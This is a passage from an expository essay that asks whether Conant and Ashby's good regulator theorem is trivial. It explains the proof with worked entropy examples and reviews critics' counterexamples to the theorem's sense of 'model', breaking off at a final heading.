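# Is the Good Regulator Theorem Trivial?

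## The theorem and the claim made for it

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the field that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It concerns regulators, which are devices, organisms or people that act on a system to hold some outcome steady, as a pilot holds a course in shifting wind. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the theorem in 1970 in the *International Journal of Systems Science*. Their paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, has served as the theorem's summary ever since. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, according to Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and they still disagree about whether its mathematics supports its title.

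### Conant, Ashby and their question

Ashby (1903–1972) trained in medicine and spent some thirty years as a psychiatrist and research pathologist, doing much of his early theoretical work in his spare time. In 1946 he noted in his journal an idea for an "isomorphism making machine", according to the University of Illinois Archives' profile *W. Ross Ashby*. The idea became the homeostat, an electromechanical device that could adapt its own behaviour, which he tested successfully in March 1948. Two books made his name, *Design for a Brain* (1952) and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The second has separate sections on isomorphic and homomorphic machines, and both notions return in the 1970 article. Ashby held a chair at the University of Illinois from 1961 to 1970, according to his *Autobiography* (1972), a list of dates and posts. Conant worked in information engineering at the university's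 Chicago campus. In 1969 he had published a study of how much information regulation requires, and after Ashby's death Conant (1981) edited *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of Ashby's papers.

By 1970 people were building models of air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. They hoped the models would help, but a sceptical sponsor could always reply that some other method would do better and that the model was a waste of time. This practical problem led Conant and Ashby to ask whether model-making is a necessary part of regulation or one option among several.

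Conant and Ashby had two readers in mind. One was an engineer about to design a traffic regulator for an airport, who would want to know before starting that work on a model would not be wasted. The other was a student of the brain. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building a model of its surroundings, but only as a possibility. If regulation required a model, then the brain, which regulates its owner's chances of survival, would have to contain one, and experimenters could look for it.

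### System, regulator, outcome

Conant and Ashby took their general picture of regulation from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and illustrated it with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. Disturbances come from the angle of the bird's flight, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The *system*, S, includes everything about the bird and the gun outside the hunter's brain (they also call it the "reguland"). The *regulator*, R, is what goes on in the brain. Together they produce an *outcome*, Z, and the set of good outcomes consists of those in which the shot hits the bird. At an airport, the disturbances would be snow, changing demand and mechanical emergencies, the system would be the positions and fuel levels of the aircraft, and the regulator would be the control tower.

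The theorem involves only the system's state S, the regulator's action R and the outcome Z. Each state s occurs with some probability P(s). The regulator takes an action r, and a fixed rule ψ then gives the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). When there are only a few states and actions, the whole rule can be written as a table. Suppose the pheasant can break only left or right, and the hunter, who carries a double-barrelled gun, has three possible actions.

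| Action | Bird breaks left | Bird breaks right |
|---|---|---|
| Swing left, fire first barrel | hit | miss |
| Swing left, fire second barrel | hit | miss |
| Swing right, fire first barrel | miss | hit |

The first two rows agree in every column. Actions that give the same outcome in the same state are *tied*, and the hunter's choice among them doesn't affect the result.

The regulator contributes a *policy*, written P(R|S), which gives the probability of each action for each state of the system. One policy for the hunter is to swing right when the bird breaks right and, when it breaks left, to swing left and toss a coin to choose the barrel. Another is to ignore the bird and toss a coin between left and right. The action can depend on the exact state of the system, so a regulator in this setting can respond to that state without any error of perception.

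Conant and Ashby chose this arrangement deliberately. They distinguish regulation by error, in which the regulator reacts once the outcome has begun to drift, from regulation by cause, in which it reacts to the disturbance itself. Their example is a cow. Part of its brain raises heat production once its blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past the animal, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. Regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas regulation by cause can in principle remove all of it. From that point on they deal with regulation by cause, though they remark that much of the argument also applies to regulation by error.

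### What counts as success

A natural test of a regulator is whether the outcome always falls among the good ones. Conant and Ashby mention this test, and also the engineer's habit of measuring how far a numerical outcome strays on average from its target. They adopt a third, the *outcome entropy* H(Z), which is Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z),

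where the sum runs over all outcomes that have some chance of occurring. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For a fair coin the two probabilities are ½ and ½, each term contributes ½, and the entropy is 1 bit. For an outcome that never varies, the single probability is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the entropy. Conant and Ashby prefer entropy because it applies even where one can sort outcomes into kinds but cannot measure them on a scale, as with the species of fish that come up in a trawl.

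The outcome entropy of a policy depends on the probability of each outcome z, which is the sum of P(s) × P(r|s) over every pair of action and state that leads to z. If the bird breaks left or right equally often, the hunter who tosses a coin for the direction hits half the time, and the outcome entropy is 1 bit. The hunter who follows the bird hits every time, so the entropy is zero. It is also zero for a hunter who always swings the wrong way and misses every time, because entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary, not whether anyone wants them.

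In the 1970 paper, an *optimal regulator* is one whose policy makes H(Z) as small as the table ψ and the probabilities of the states allow. That minimum can be above zero, because in some tables no policy brings every state to the same outcome.

### What counts as a model

Conant and Ashby found "model" much harder to define than "regulation". Their first example is a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which shrinks all three dimensions by the same factor. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, and a map of an underground railway preserves the connections between stations but not the distances. Further small steps lead to correspondences that only a mathematician could describe, and they found no natural boundary along the way between models and everything else.

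Mathematicians describe such correspondences using *mappings*. A mapping is a rule that assigns to each member of one collection exactly one member of another. For example, each person in a theatre audience maps to the row they sit in. This mapping merges people, since everyone in row F maps to the same row. The mapping from people to seats is *injective*, meaning that different people map to different seats, so one can work back from the seat to the person. A mapping can even merge everything, as when every journey on a flat-fare bus maps to the same price.

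None of this requires the mapping to respect any relations among the things it connects. A *homomorphism* does. Take the mapping from a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour clock, which sends 15:00 to 3 o'clock. Ten hours after 15:00 comes 01:00, and ten hours after 3 o'clock comes 1 o'clock, so it does not matter whether one adds the hours first and converts afterwards or the other way round. In symbols, a homomorphism h satisfies

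h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∗′ h(b),

where ∗ is the operation in the first collection (here, adding hours on the large dial) and ∗′ the matching operation in the second. The clock mapping preserves the arithmetic of hours even though it merges 3:00 with 15:00. An *isomorphism* preserves structure and merges nothing, so one can reverse it without loss. The English and French names of the weekdays correspond in this way: Monday goes to *lundi*, the day after Monday goes to the day after *lundi*, and one can translate back.

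There are several ways to define these ideas for machines. In the version that Conant and Ashby take from the computer scientists Hartmanis and Stearns, one machine is a homomorphic image of another if corresponding inputs lead, through corresponding internal states, to corresponding outputs. Weaker versions ignore the internal states. There seemed to be as many definitions of isomorphism as of model, and Conant and Ashby concede that a writer could therefore apparently make "practically any assertion one likes", including their own title, and then make it true by adjusting the definitions. They reply that one case is self-contained enough to deserve its own statement.

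### The theorem and the words around it

That case is the theorem. In the wording of 1970, the events that "the simplest optimal regulator" of a system S produces "are related to the events S by a mapping" h from S to R. As a formula:

R = h(S).

The state of the system determines the regulator's action, with no randomness. A regulator of this kind is *state-determined*. "Optimal" means, as above, that H(Z) is as small as possible. "Simplest" means that the regulator doesn't randomize between tied actions. A hunter who tosses a coin to choose between the two barrels is optimal, since the bird falls either way, but the coin toss adds nothing. Without it, the hunter follows a rule, h, of swinging left and firing the first barrel if the bird goes left, and swinging right if it goes right. The proof takes less than a page and relies on one property of entropy.

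Conant and Ashby then restate the result "somewhat less rigorously". They write that the best regulator is a model of the system in the sense that its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". The word "model" does not occur in the theorem itself. In this 1970 restatement, a regulator is a model of a system if some mapping leads from the system's states to the regulator's actions. They call this relation a type of isomorphism and express it by the condition that, for every input i the system and regulator share, the regulator's response is h applied to the system's response. The condition does not require h to be injective.

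Elsewhere in the article, Conant and Ashby claim more than the theorem states. In the title, *every* good regulator must be a model. In the abstract, they write that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with its system, and conclude that nobody can regulate well without a model. In the discussion, they claim that the theorem changes the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory" and founds a "theoretical neurology". They compare the brain with the heart. Hydraulic engineers understand pumps, so they know what a heart should do and can measure how efficiently it does it, and Conant and Ashby argue that the theory of regulation now makes the same possible for the brain. They consider it settled that the brain models its environment, writing that "it must".

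Later writers have mostly taken up the larger claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, trace the title's influence on cognitive science down to recent work on the free-energy principle, the theory that organisms persist by keeping their sensory surprise low. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, counts the idea among the foundations of predictive theories of the brain but reports complaints that the original definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose. Even *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which criticizes computational theories of mind and denies that the theorem has any bearing on consciousness, grants "entirely" that regulation requires an internal model. The Santa Fe Institute reprinted the article among its foundational papers in complexity science, with a commentary, *Requisite Complexity*, in which the physicist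 James Crutchfield treats it as a forerunner of current research on complex systems.

The objection that the theorem is trivial concerns the word "model". Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a triviality argument as an objection that a definition is too permissive because it covers many cases it plainly should not, as well as those it should. In the 1970 sense, any mapping from system to regulator makes the regulator a model. A regulator that takes the same action whatever happens then counts as a model of its system, and so does one that simply copies the state it receives. Neither predicts anything or contains anything that an engineer or a neuroscientist would ordinarily call a model. If that is all the word means, the theorem can be correct and still give no reason to think that a brain, or any other successful regulator, contains a representation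 of the world it deals with.

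## What the proof shows, step by step

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what Conant and Ashby prove about the mapping h, which readers have found hard to work out. In a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*, the mathematician John Baez wrote that he got stuck on the paper's nonstandard notation and unclear hypotheses, and he guessed at the theorem's "essential core" instead. Wentworth outlined the argument in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) before proposing repairs, and Harwood later wrote it out in full. In both accounts, the proof consists of a lemma about the outcomes an optimal policy can produce, followed by a rule for choosing between tied actions.

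### An example with three states

Harwood illustrates the proof with a system that has three equally likely states, s1, s2 and s3. The regulator has three actions, and the outcomes are a, b and c.

| Action | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | b | c |
| r2 | c | a | c |
| r3 | b | a | a |

There are two ties. In s2, r2 and r3 both give a, and in s3, r1 and r2 both give c. No single action gives the same outcome in every state, so a regulator can keep the outcome constant here only by varying its action with the state.

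Consider a regulator that takes r2 in s2 and r3 in s3, which gives a both times, but tosses a fair coin between r1 and r2 in s1. Outcome a then has probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 and outcome c has probability 1/6, so that

H(Z) = (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

### The lemma

By the lemma, all the actions that an optimal policy takes with positive probability in a given state of the system lead to the same outcome. The regulator may still choose among those actions at random, but the choice doesn't affect the outcome, so anyone who knows the state and the policy can predict the outcome with certainty. Harwood writes this as H(Z|S) = 0, where H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the state.

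Conant and Ashby argue by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy breaks the rule, so that in some state it sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. A designer could then change the policy in that state alone, moving a little probability from one action to the other. Let Δ be the amount moved, as a share of all occasions and not just those on which this state occurs. One outcome's total probability rises by Δ, the other's falls by Δ, and the rest stay the same. Since the policy takes both actions some of the time, the designer can move probability in either direction, and so can always add to whichever outcome was already more probable.

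Doing so lowers the entropy. Let p be the larger of the two total probabilities and q the smaller. Only two terms of H(Z) change, and as Δ grows they change at the rate

dH/dΔ = log₂(q − Δ) − log₂(p + Δ).

This is negative, because q − Δ is less than p + Δ. The altered policy has a lower H(Z) than the original, so the original was not optimal. If the two outcomes start equally probable, shifting probability from either one to the other makes them unequal and lowers the entropy.

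In the example, the coin toss in s1 leads to either outcome a or outcome c. Outcome a has a total probability of 5/6, so the designer should shift probability from r2 to r1. If the regulator takes r1 three times out of four in s1, H(Z) drops from 0.65 to 0.41 bits. If it always takes r1, the outcome is always a and H(Z) is zero. Shifting probability toward r2 makes regulation worse. If the regulator always takes r2 in s1, outcome c occurs a third of the time and H(Z) rises to 0.92 bits.

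The designer has to compare the probabilities of outcomes across all states, so the best action in one state depends on what the regulator does in the others. Suppose the regulator took r1 in s2 and s3, giving b and c. Then r1 would be the worst action in s1, because it would add a third outcome and raise H(Z) to 1.58 bits, while r2 or r3 would repeat an outcome and give an H(Z) of 0.92 bits. Wentworth sees this dependence as a qualitative difference between minimizing entropy and maximizing expected utility, where the designer can choose the action for each state separately.

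The lemma gives a necessary condition for optimality, but not a sufficient one. A regulator that takes r2 in s1, r2 in s2 and r1 in s3 produces the outcomes c, a and c. It is deterministic, and changing its action in any single state would not lower the entropy of its outcomes, which is 0.92 bits. To reach zero, it would have to change its actions in both s1 and s3.

### Tied actions and the word "simplest"

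An optimal policy can therefore randomize only among tied actions. For example, a regulator could use r1 in s1 and r3 in s3, but toss a coin between r2 and r3 in s2. Every state leads to a, so H(Z) is zero, but the state doesn't determine the action. H(R|S) measures this randomness as the average uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the state. That uncertainty is 1 bit in s2 and zero in the other two states, which averages to 1/3 bit.

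To eliminate this randomness, Conant and Ashby "arbitrarily select" one of the actions that the policy sometimes takes in each state, and set its probability to 1 and the others' to 0. Because the actions are tied, H(Z) stays at its minimum. The policy now assigns exactly one action to each state, so R = h(S), which completes the proof.

In the example, the procedure can end in either of two policies. One assigns r1, r2 and r3 to the three states in order, and the other assigns r1, r3 and r3. Both are optimal and deterministic. The theorem refers to "the simplest optimal regulator", as though there were only one, but Conant and Ashby allow for "regulator(s)" in their comments on the proof, and the plural is needed here.

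How much "simplest" narrows the choice of policy depends on how we measure simplicity. Conant and Ashby call a policy made of ones and zeros the simplest "in an obvious sense", which most naturally means that it minimizes H(R|S), the entropy of the action given the state. Every state-determined policy scores zero on that measure, so it does not distinguish between them. Simplicity could also mean that a regulator's actions vary little overall, as measured by H(R), the entropy of the action when the state is unknown. The two measures rank the optimal policies differently.

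| What the regulator does in s2 | Outcome entropy, H(Z) | Entropy of the action, given the state | Entropy of the action, H(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always r2 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| coin toss between r2 and r3 | 0 | 0.33 bits | 1.46 bits |
| always r3 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 bits |

Judged by H(R), the regulator that always takes r3 in s2 is the simplest of the three, and the one that tosses a coin is simpler than the one that always takes r2. The reason lies in an identity from information theory,

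H(R) = H(R|S) + I(R;S),

where the mutual information I(R;S) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the state. Minimizing H(R|S) removes only the noise. Minimizing H(R) also penalizes any dependence on the state beyond what success requires, and so favours mappings that merge states, which bears on whether h deserves to be called a model.

The theorem holds on either reading. An optimal policy with the smallest H(R) cannot randomize between tied actions, because a designer could lower H(R) by shifting probability towards whichever action is more common overall, as in the lemma. But minimizing H(R) doesn't always single out one regulator either. If the pheasant is equally likely to break left or right, one hunter could fire the first barrel when it goes left and the second when it goes right, and another could do the reverse. Both would have an H(R) of 1 bit.

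Conant and Ashby don't count an optimal regulator as a model if it chooses randomly between equally good actions, and they dismiss all such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues conclude from this that the theorem covers only some good regulators.

### A shorter proof

One can derive R = h(S) without the lemma by using the *concavity* of entropy, which means that the entropy of a blend of two probability distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Someone who doesn't know which distribution an outcome came from faces at least as much uncertainty, on average, as someone who does.

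Any policy that randomizes is equivalent to a lottery over policies that don't. The regulator could toss all its coins in advance and write the results on a card that lists one action for each state. The regulator from the start of the example, which tosses a coin in s1, draws one of two cards with equal probability. The first lists r1, r2, r3 and has an outcome entropy of zero. The second lists r2, r2, r3 and has an outcome entropy of 0.92 bits. Their average is 0.46 bits, while the lottery's outcome entropy is 0.65 bits. Since a lottery's entropy can't be lower than the average of its cards, at least one card must do as well as the lottery. Each card is a state-determined policy, so a regulator never needs to randomize.

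The same argument has a geometric form. For each state, the possible probabilities of r1, r2 and r3 make up a triangle whose corners are the three pure actions. A complete policy consists of one point from each of three such triangles, so the set of policies has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 corners, and each corner is a card. The probability of an outcome is a sum of terms P(s) × P(r|s), so it varies linearly with the policy, and H(Z) is a concave function of the policy. A concave function on a set with flat sides, such as this one, always attains its minimum at a corner.

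This means that anyone looking for the best regulator need consider only mappings from S to R, as Conant and Ashby also note, so the search covers a finite list instead of infinitely many policies. Of the 27 mappings in the example, two give an outcome entropy of zero, eighteen give 0.92 bits and seven give 1.58 bits. With ten states and ten actions, the list already contains ten billion mappings.

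Control theory has a closely related result. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd stated that in *open-loop* control, where the controller acts without observing the system, no random mixture of control settings can reduce the system's entropy more than the best single setting. They proved this in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, using concavity. One of their examples is a controller that can either leave a binary digit alone or flip it. Suppose the digit is 0 nine times out of ten, which gives it an entropy of 0.47 bits. Always leaving it or always flipping it keeps the entropy at 0.47 bits, but choosing between the two by tossing a fair coin raises it to 1 bit.

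This result also applies to the 1970 setting, even though the regulator there observes the system. We can treat each card as a single control setting, which the regulator fixes before it sees the state. Drawing a card at random is then a mixture of settings in exactly Touchette and Lloyd's sense, so their theorem implies that a state-determined optimum exists.

Concavity alone implies that at least one optimal policy is state-determined. The lemma is somewhat stronger, since it shows that the state determines the outcome under every optimal policy, including those that randomize between tied actions. It depends on entropy being *strictly* concave, meaning that a blend of two different distributions always has more entropy than the average of their entropies.

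### Other measures of success

None of this reasoning is peculiar to keeping an outcome steady. Suppose that each outcome z has a cost L(z) and the regulator's task is to keep the average cost low. The average is

E[L] = Σ P(s) × P(r|s) × L(ψ(r, s)),

with the sum running over all pairs of states and actions. This is linear in the policy, and a linear function also attains its minimum at a corner. One can even find the best policy state by state, by taking the cheapest action in each. The engineer's criterion that Conant and Ashby mention and set aside, the mean squared distance from a target, is an average cost of this kind, so adopting it would not have changed the form of their conclusion.

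In the example, suppose that outcome c has a loss of 0 and that a and b each have a loss of 1. The action with the lowest loss is r2 in s1 and either r1 or r2 in s3, while every action in s2 has a loss of 1. A regulator that takes r2 in every state therefore achieves the lowest possible average loss, 1/3. By the 1970 standard it is a poor regulator, because its outcomes have an entropy of 0.92 bits when zero was achievable. It is still state-determined, because its action is a constant function of the system's state.

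The lemma does not carry over to these costs. A regulator can toss a coin between r1 and r2 in s2, sometimes producing b and sometimes a, and still have the lowest possible average cost. Knowing the state is then not enough to predict the outcome. Minimizing entropy ensures that the state determines the outcome, but a state-determined optimum would exist even without using entropy.

Decision theorists know many cases in which some best policy involves no randomness. Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility and finds the theorem simpler and more intuitive in that form. In a comment on Wentworth's post, AI researcher Alex Turner says that even the general description overstates the original theorem. In Turner's reading, it shows only that "there's a deterministic way to minimize outcome entropy".

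Randomness does help with some goals. Suppose a computer must divide identical requests evenly between two servers and has no memory of where it sent the last one. A fixed rule would send every request to the same server, but a coin toss would split them roughly evenly. This goal requires outcomes to be as varied as possible, which reverses the concavity argument. Whether there is a state-determined optimum therefore depends on the kind of goal, and there is one when the goal is low entropy or low average cost.

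### What the proof assumes

Conant and Ashby describe their conditions as "very broad". The most important is the form of the policy, P(R|S). Wentworth points out that the paper begins with a regulator that receives some input of its own and then, without comment, carries out the mathematics for one with perfect information about S. The concavity argument shows what becomes of the result without that information. A regulator that sees only a noisy reading of the state has an optimal rule that assigns an action to each reading. Its action is then a function of what it sees, and two occasions with the same state may call forth different actions. (Regulators that see the disturbance instead of S raise a separate question.)

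The proof also assumes that ψ is deterministic. If noise can alter the result of an action, as a gust of wind might, the probability of each outcome still varies linearly with the policy, so some state-determined policy is still optimal. Touchette and Lloyd allow for this sort of noise in their version. The lemma does need rewording. If an optimal policy mixes two actions in one state, those actions must give the same *probabilities* of the outcomes, but the state no longer determines which outcome occurs.

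The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the states, P(S), stay fixed. As Harwood notes, the argument works for any such probabilities, but the resulting mapping can depend on them. Suppose that r3 in the example breaks down, leaving only r1 and r2. State s3 now always gives c, and no policy can produce the same outcome in all three states. Let s1 occur half the time, s2 three-eighths of the time and s3 one-eighth. The best regulator takes r1 in s1 and r2 in s2, so that both give a, and H(Z) is 0.54 bits. If s2 and s3 then exchange probabilities, keeping the old mapping gives 0.95 bits. The regulator can get back to 0.54 by switching to r2 in s1, so that s1 and s3 both give c. Conant and Ashby write that when the statistics of the system drift slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which P(S) is nearly constant, and the best regulator changes its mapping as the statistics change.

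Finally, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal policies give the outcomes the same probabilities, on the grounds that the alternative "would merely complicate this proof". This assumption can be false. With r3 still unavailable and the three states equally likely again, a regulator can produce a, a and c in the three states, or c, a and c, or c, b and c. Each policy gives the minimum entropy of 0.92 bits, but the outcome probabilities differ. The proof still holds, because the lemma works by improving a single policy, without comparing optimal policies, and the tie-breaking step also uses only one policy.

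The failure does mean that two actions can be equally good without giving the same outcome. Suppose this regulator takes r2 in s1, which gives c. In s2 it can then take r1, which gives b, or r2, which gives a. Either choice leaves H(Z) at 0.92 bits. If it chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, all three outcomes occur and H(Z) rises to 1.25 bits.

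## The case that the theorem is trivial

The proof guarantees that some mapping h takes the system's states to the actions of a simplest optimal regulator, and it places no further condition on h. Most critics accept this result but object to the step from "R = h(S)" to "R is a model of S". In a typical verdict, *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the theorem "correct but trivial" and rejects the conclusion that Conant and Ashby drew from it.

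### Triviality arguments

Philosophers of mind have long had a similar dispute about the word "computation". On the simplest account, a physical object runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the physical changes follow the program's steps. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer, 2019) describes two criticisms of this account. In 1988 Hilary Putnam proved that it makes every open physical system an implementation of every finite-state machine without inputs. He divided the system's history into as many pieces as the program needs and grouped them into "states" to match the program's. John Searle claimed that the molecules in his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor. If having a mind only requires running the right program, then on this account a wall or a bucket of water might have one.

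Triviality arguments like this one work by counterexample, and Thobani lists three responses. One can reject the definition and look for a better one, drop the concept because it is no longer useful, or "bite the bullet" and accept that the concept applies far more widely than anyone had thought.

The argument about minds also needs the premise, which its users often leave unstated, that running the right program is *sufficient* for having a mind. Schweizer points out that without this premise, one can consistently claim that a brain thinks by running some program, that a bucket of water runs the same program under some mapping, and that the bucket has no mind. Schweizer rejects the argument by denying the premise.

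The objection to the good regulator theorem is that some regulators are obviously not models. Such a regulator is a counterexample only if a mapping from the system S to the regulator R is sufficient to make R a model. Conant and Ashby need it to be sufficient, because their proof shows only that the mapping exists.

### A fixed putter and a copied number

Thobani's counterexample is a golfer's putt. The system's state is the location of the hole, the regulator's action is the angle of the putter, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees, and the outcome is whether the ball goes in. The ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. Every policy is therefore optimal, and one of the simplest is to fix the putter at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so this angle is a function of the hole's location, and the putter is a model of that location in the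 1970 sense. Thobani sees no interesting sense in which the putter models the hole's location or anything else.

A constant action can be optimal even when the choice of action matters, so the point does not depend on the degenerate case where there is nothing to regulate. In the three-state table with r3 unavailable and the states equally likely, a regulator that always takes r2 produces c, a and c, with an outcome entropy of 0.92 bits, and no policy does better. A regulator that always takes r1 produces a, b and c, which gives 1.58 bits, the worst possible result. The designer therefore has to choose the right action, but can choose it once, without looking at the state.

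Harwood reaches the same conclusion after working through the proof. When h is injective, one can infer the state from the regulator's action, and might call that a kind of model. In other setups, a good regulator takes the same action whatever the state, and Harwood doesn't think it sensible to call that a model. Harwood prefers to see the theorem as a neat result about random variables and entropy, and agreed in a reply to a reader that it has nothing to do with modelling.

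Wentworth's counterexample is at the opposite extreme. However complex the system is, the regulator could be the identity function, which returns the state unchanged, and this too would count as a model. Such a regulator can be optimal. For example, a shop that wants to keep its stock constant could order each evening exactly what it sold that day. The state is the day's sales, the action is the size of the order, and the outcome, the overall change in stock, is always zero. The shopkeeper only copies a number from the till to an order form, which requires no idea of why customers came or how many will come tomorrow. Wentworth says that people usually use "making a model" to mean reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about them, and the shopkeeper has nothing to reconstruct.

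These two cases make it hard to repair the definition by specifying how much information a regulator's actions must carry about the state. The putter's angle carries no information about the hole, so requiring some information would exclude the putter but keep the order form. The order form carries all the information about the day's sales, so requiring the regulator to simplify by merging some states would exclude only the order form. Requiring some but not all of the information would exclude both, but it would also exclude any model detailed enough to leave nothing out.

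Another problem is that R = h(S) lets someone who knows the system's state work out the regulator's action, whereas we usually want a model so that we can learn about the system from it. According to *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, "making a model is necessary" could mean either that the regulator has to use the system's state to compute its action or that one can recover the state from the action. Both claims fail for a task like Thobani's putt, in which the state makes no difference to the outcome.

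The same post objects to the word "isomorphism" in the 1970 article because, under the condition given there, a constant function is "isomorphic" to every function. An isomorphism must be symmetric, and this relation isn't. The putter's angle is a function of the hole's location, but the location is not a function of the angle. The post mistakenly says that the relation isn't transitive, but if A is a function of B and B is a function of C, then A is a function of C.

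### Twenty-seven models

With all three actions working again, the three-state table shows that the definition has little to do with success or information. All 27 of its state-determined policies are mappings from S to R and therefore models in the 1970 sense, but only two are optimal. The number of bits that a policy's actions reveal about the state, I(R;S), depends here only on how many different actions the policy uses.

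| Information about the state | Policies with H(Z) = 0 | Policies with H(Z) = 0.92 bits | Policies with H(Z) = 1.58 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (one action) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.92 bits (two actions) | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 1.58 bits (three actions) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The regulator that always takes r1 is a model, and it is in the top right-hand cell. Its action reveals nothing about the state, and its outcomes are as varied as they can be. Two other policies have equally varied outcomes, but their actions reveal the state completely. One of them takes r2 in s1, r1 in s2 and r3 in s3, producing c, b and a.

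The table undercuts the practical advice in the 1970 article. Conant and Ashby imagine a designer who wonders how to start and gets the answer "A model will be needed; let's build one." In their sense of "model", a designer who follows this advice could end up with any of the 27 policies, including the seven worst. Still, the fact that bad regulators can be models is not an objection by itself. The hunter who always swings the wrong way follows the bird just as closely as the hunter who hits it, and we might well say that both have the same model and one of them misuses it. If only successful regulators could count as models, the theorem would be true by definition.

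A more serious problem is that the actions of a regulator that counts as a model can carry less information about the state than the actions of one that doesn't. When the optimal regulator that tosses a fair coin between r2 and r3 in s2 takes r2, an observer knows that the state is s2. Its actions carry about 1.13 bits about the state, after subtracting the noise from the coin (1.46 − 0.33). The optimal regulator that takes r1 in s1 and r3 in both s2 and s3 carries only 0.92 bits, because its actions never distinguish s2 from s3. Yet only this second regulator is a model under the theorem's definition.

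The contrast is starker with a biased coin. Suppose that in s2 the regulator takes r2 99% of the time and r3 otherwise. It is still optimal, and its actions now carry 1.56 of the possible 1.58 bits of information about the state. But it isn't a model in the 1970 sense, because it doesn't always take the same action in s2. The regulator that always takes r1 is a model in that sense, even though its actions carry no information about the state.

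These examples also show that the definition is not empty. Putnam's argument works because anyone may choose what counts as a "state" of the wall. Conant and Ashby fix the states and actions in advance, so a regulator that randomizes in any state fails to be a model for every choice of h. The definition admits 27 policies and excludes infinitely many. But it sorts regulators by whether they randomize, which has little to do with modelling.

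### Four complaints in one word

Critics who call the theorem trivial have at least four different complaints in mind, and they don't all matter equally.

One argument is that the proof is easy. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* is a post by a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Ashby had taught. The student asked a friend and a teacher in electrical engineering about the internal model principle, a later family of results in control theory, and neither recognized it. When the student explained it, the teacher called it trivial and said that was probably why nobody knew about it. A reply to the post, evidently by Wentworth because it mentions "my own version" of the theorem, agrees completely with the post's view of the original theorem and partly with its view of that version.

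This is weak evidence. The student partly admits as much by calling the sample skewed, and the teacher was not judging the 1970 theorem. Nor is an easy proof a defect. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, yet it establishes a strong result. Conant and Ashby's proof appears to establish what every brain must contain in less than a page about entropy. That is at most a reason to suspect that the conclusion comes mainly from a definition, and to check whether it does.

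The complaint that the definition of "model" is too permissive does not depend on how hard the proof is. Even a ten-page proof that good regulators are state-determined would fall short of what the paper's title claims. As an example of what can go wrong, Thobani points to a 2013 article in which the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors cite the theorem as proof that the brain must "build and use a model" of its environment. They mean a representation that lets its owner form expectations and simulate possible futures. The theorem would support them only if it used "model" in the same sense, but it counts a putter fixed at 63 degrees as a model, and the putter can't simulate anything. This is the most serious of the four complaints, because it invalidates the inference people cite the theorem to support.

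Another complaint is that the theorem assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood's 2025 sequel to the explanation of the proof, calls the original setup restrictive partly for this reason. When people model an airport or an economy, much of the work is inferring its state from scattered, indirect evidence. The policy P(R|S) gives the regulator that state directly, which is why the shopkeeper can succeed by copying.

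This complaint is also serious, but it is easier to answer. Wentworth observes that the proof still works if the regulator receives some other input X, as long as X contains enough information to work out S exactly. Suppose the hunter sees a photograph that shows both the clouds and which way the pheasant is breaking. The simplest optimal hunter must then act on the bird's direction alone. With this change, a regulator that merely copies its input no longer counts as a model, at least when the input contains irrelevant detail, but the problem of the putter remains. Wentworth also warns that even with this change, the theorem shows only that the regulator behaves as if it works out S, not that it does so internally.

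The remaining complaint is that the definition of "simplest" already contains the conclusion. If the simplest regulator is the one with the smallest H(R|S), the theorem amounts to the claim that the optimal regulators with the least randomness have none. The only part that needs proof is that removing the randomness doesn't make regulation worse. Thobani also questions the definition, because a noiseless regulator could take more work to build than a slightly noisy one, so the regulator with the smallest H(R|S) may not be the simplest to design.

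*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* takes the opposite view, that the result holds for every optimal regulator, which would make the simplicity clause unnecessary. The hunter with the photograph is a counterexample, so Conant and Ashby do need the clause. If the bird breaks left, the hunter could fire the first barrel under a clear sky and the second under a cloudy one. The shot hits either way, so the policy is optimal, but the action is not a function of the bird's direction.

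Measuring simplicity with H(R) instead would avoid the near-circularity, but among state-determined optimal regulators that criterion favours the one whose actions carry the least information about the system. It even selects a constant action wherever one is optimal. On this reading, the simplicity clause selects against regulators that one would want to call models.

### Accepting the putter as a model

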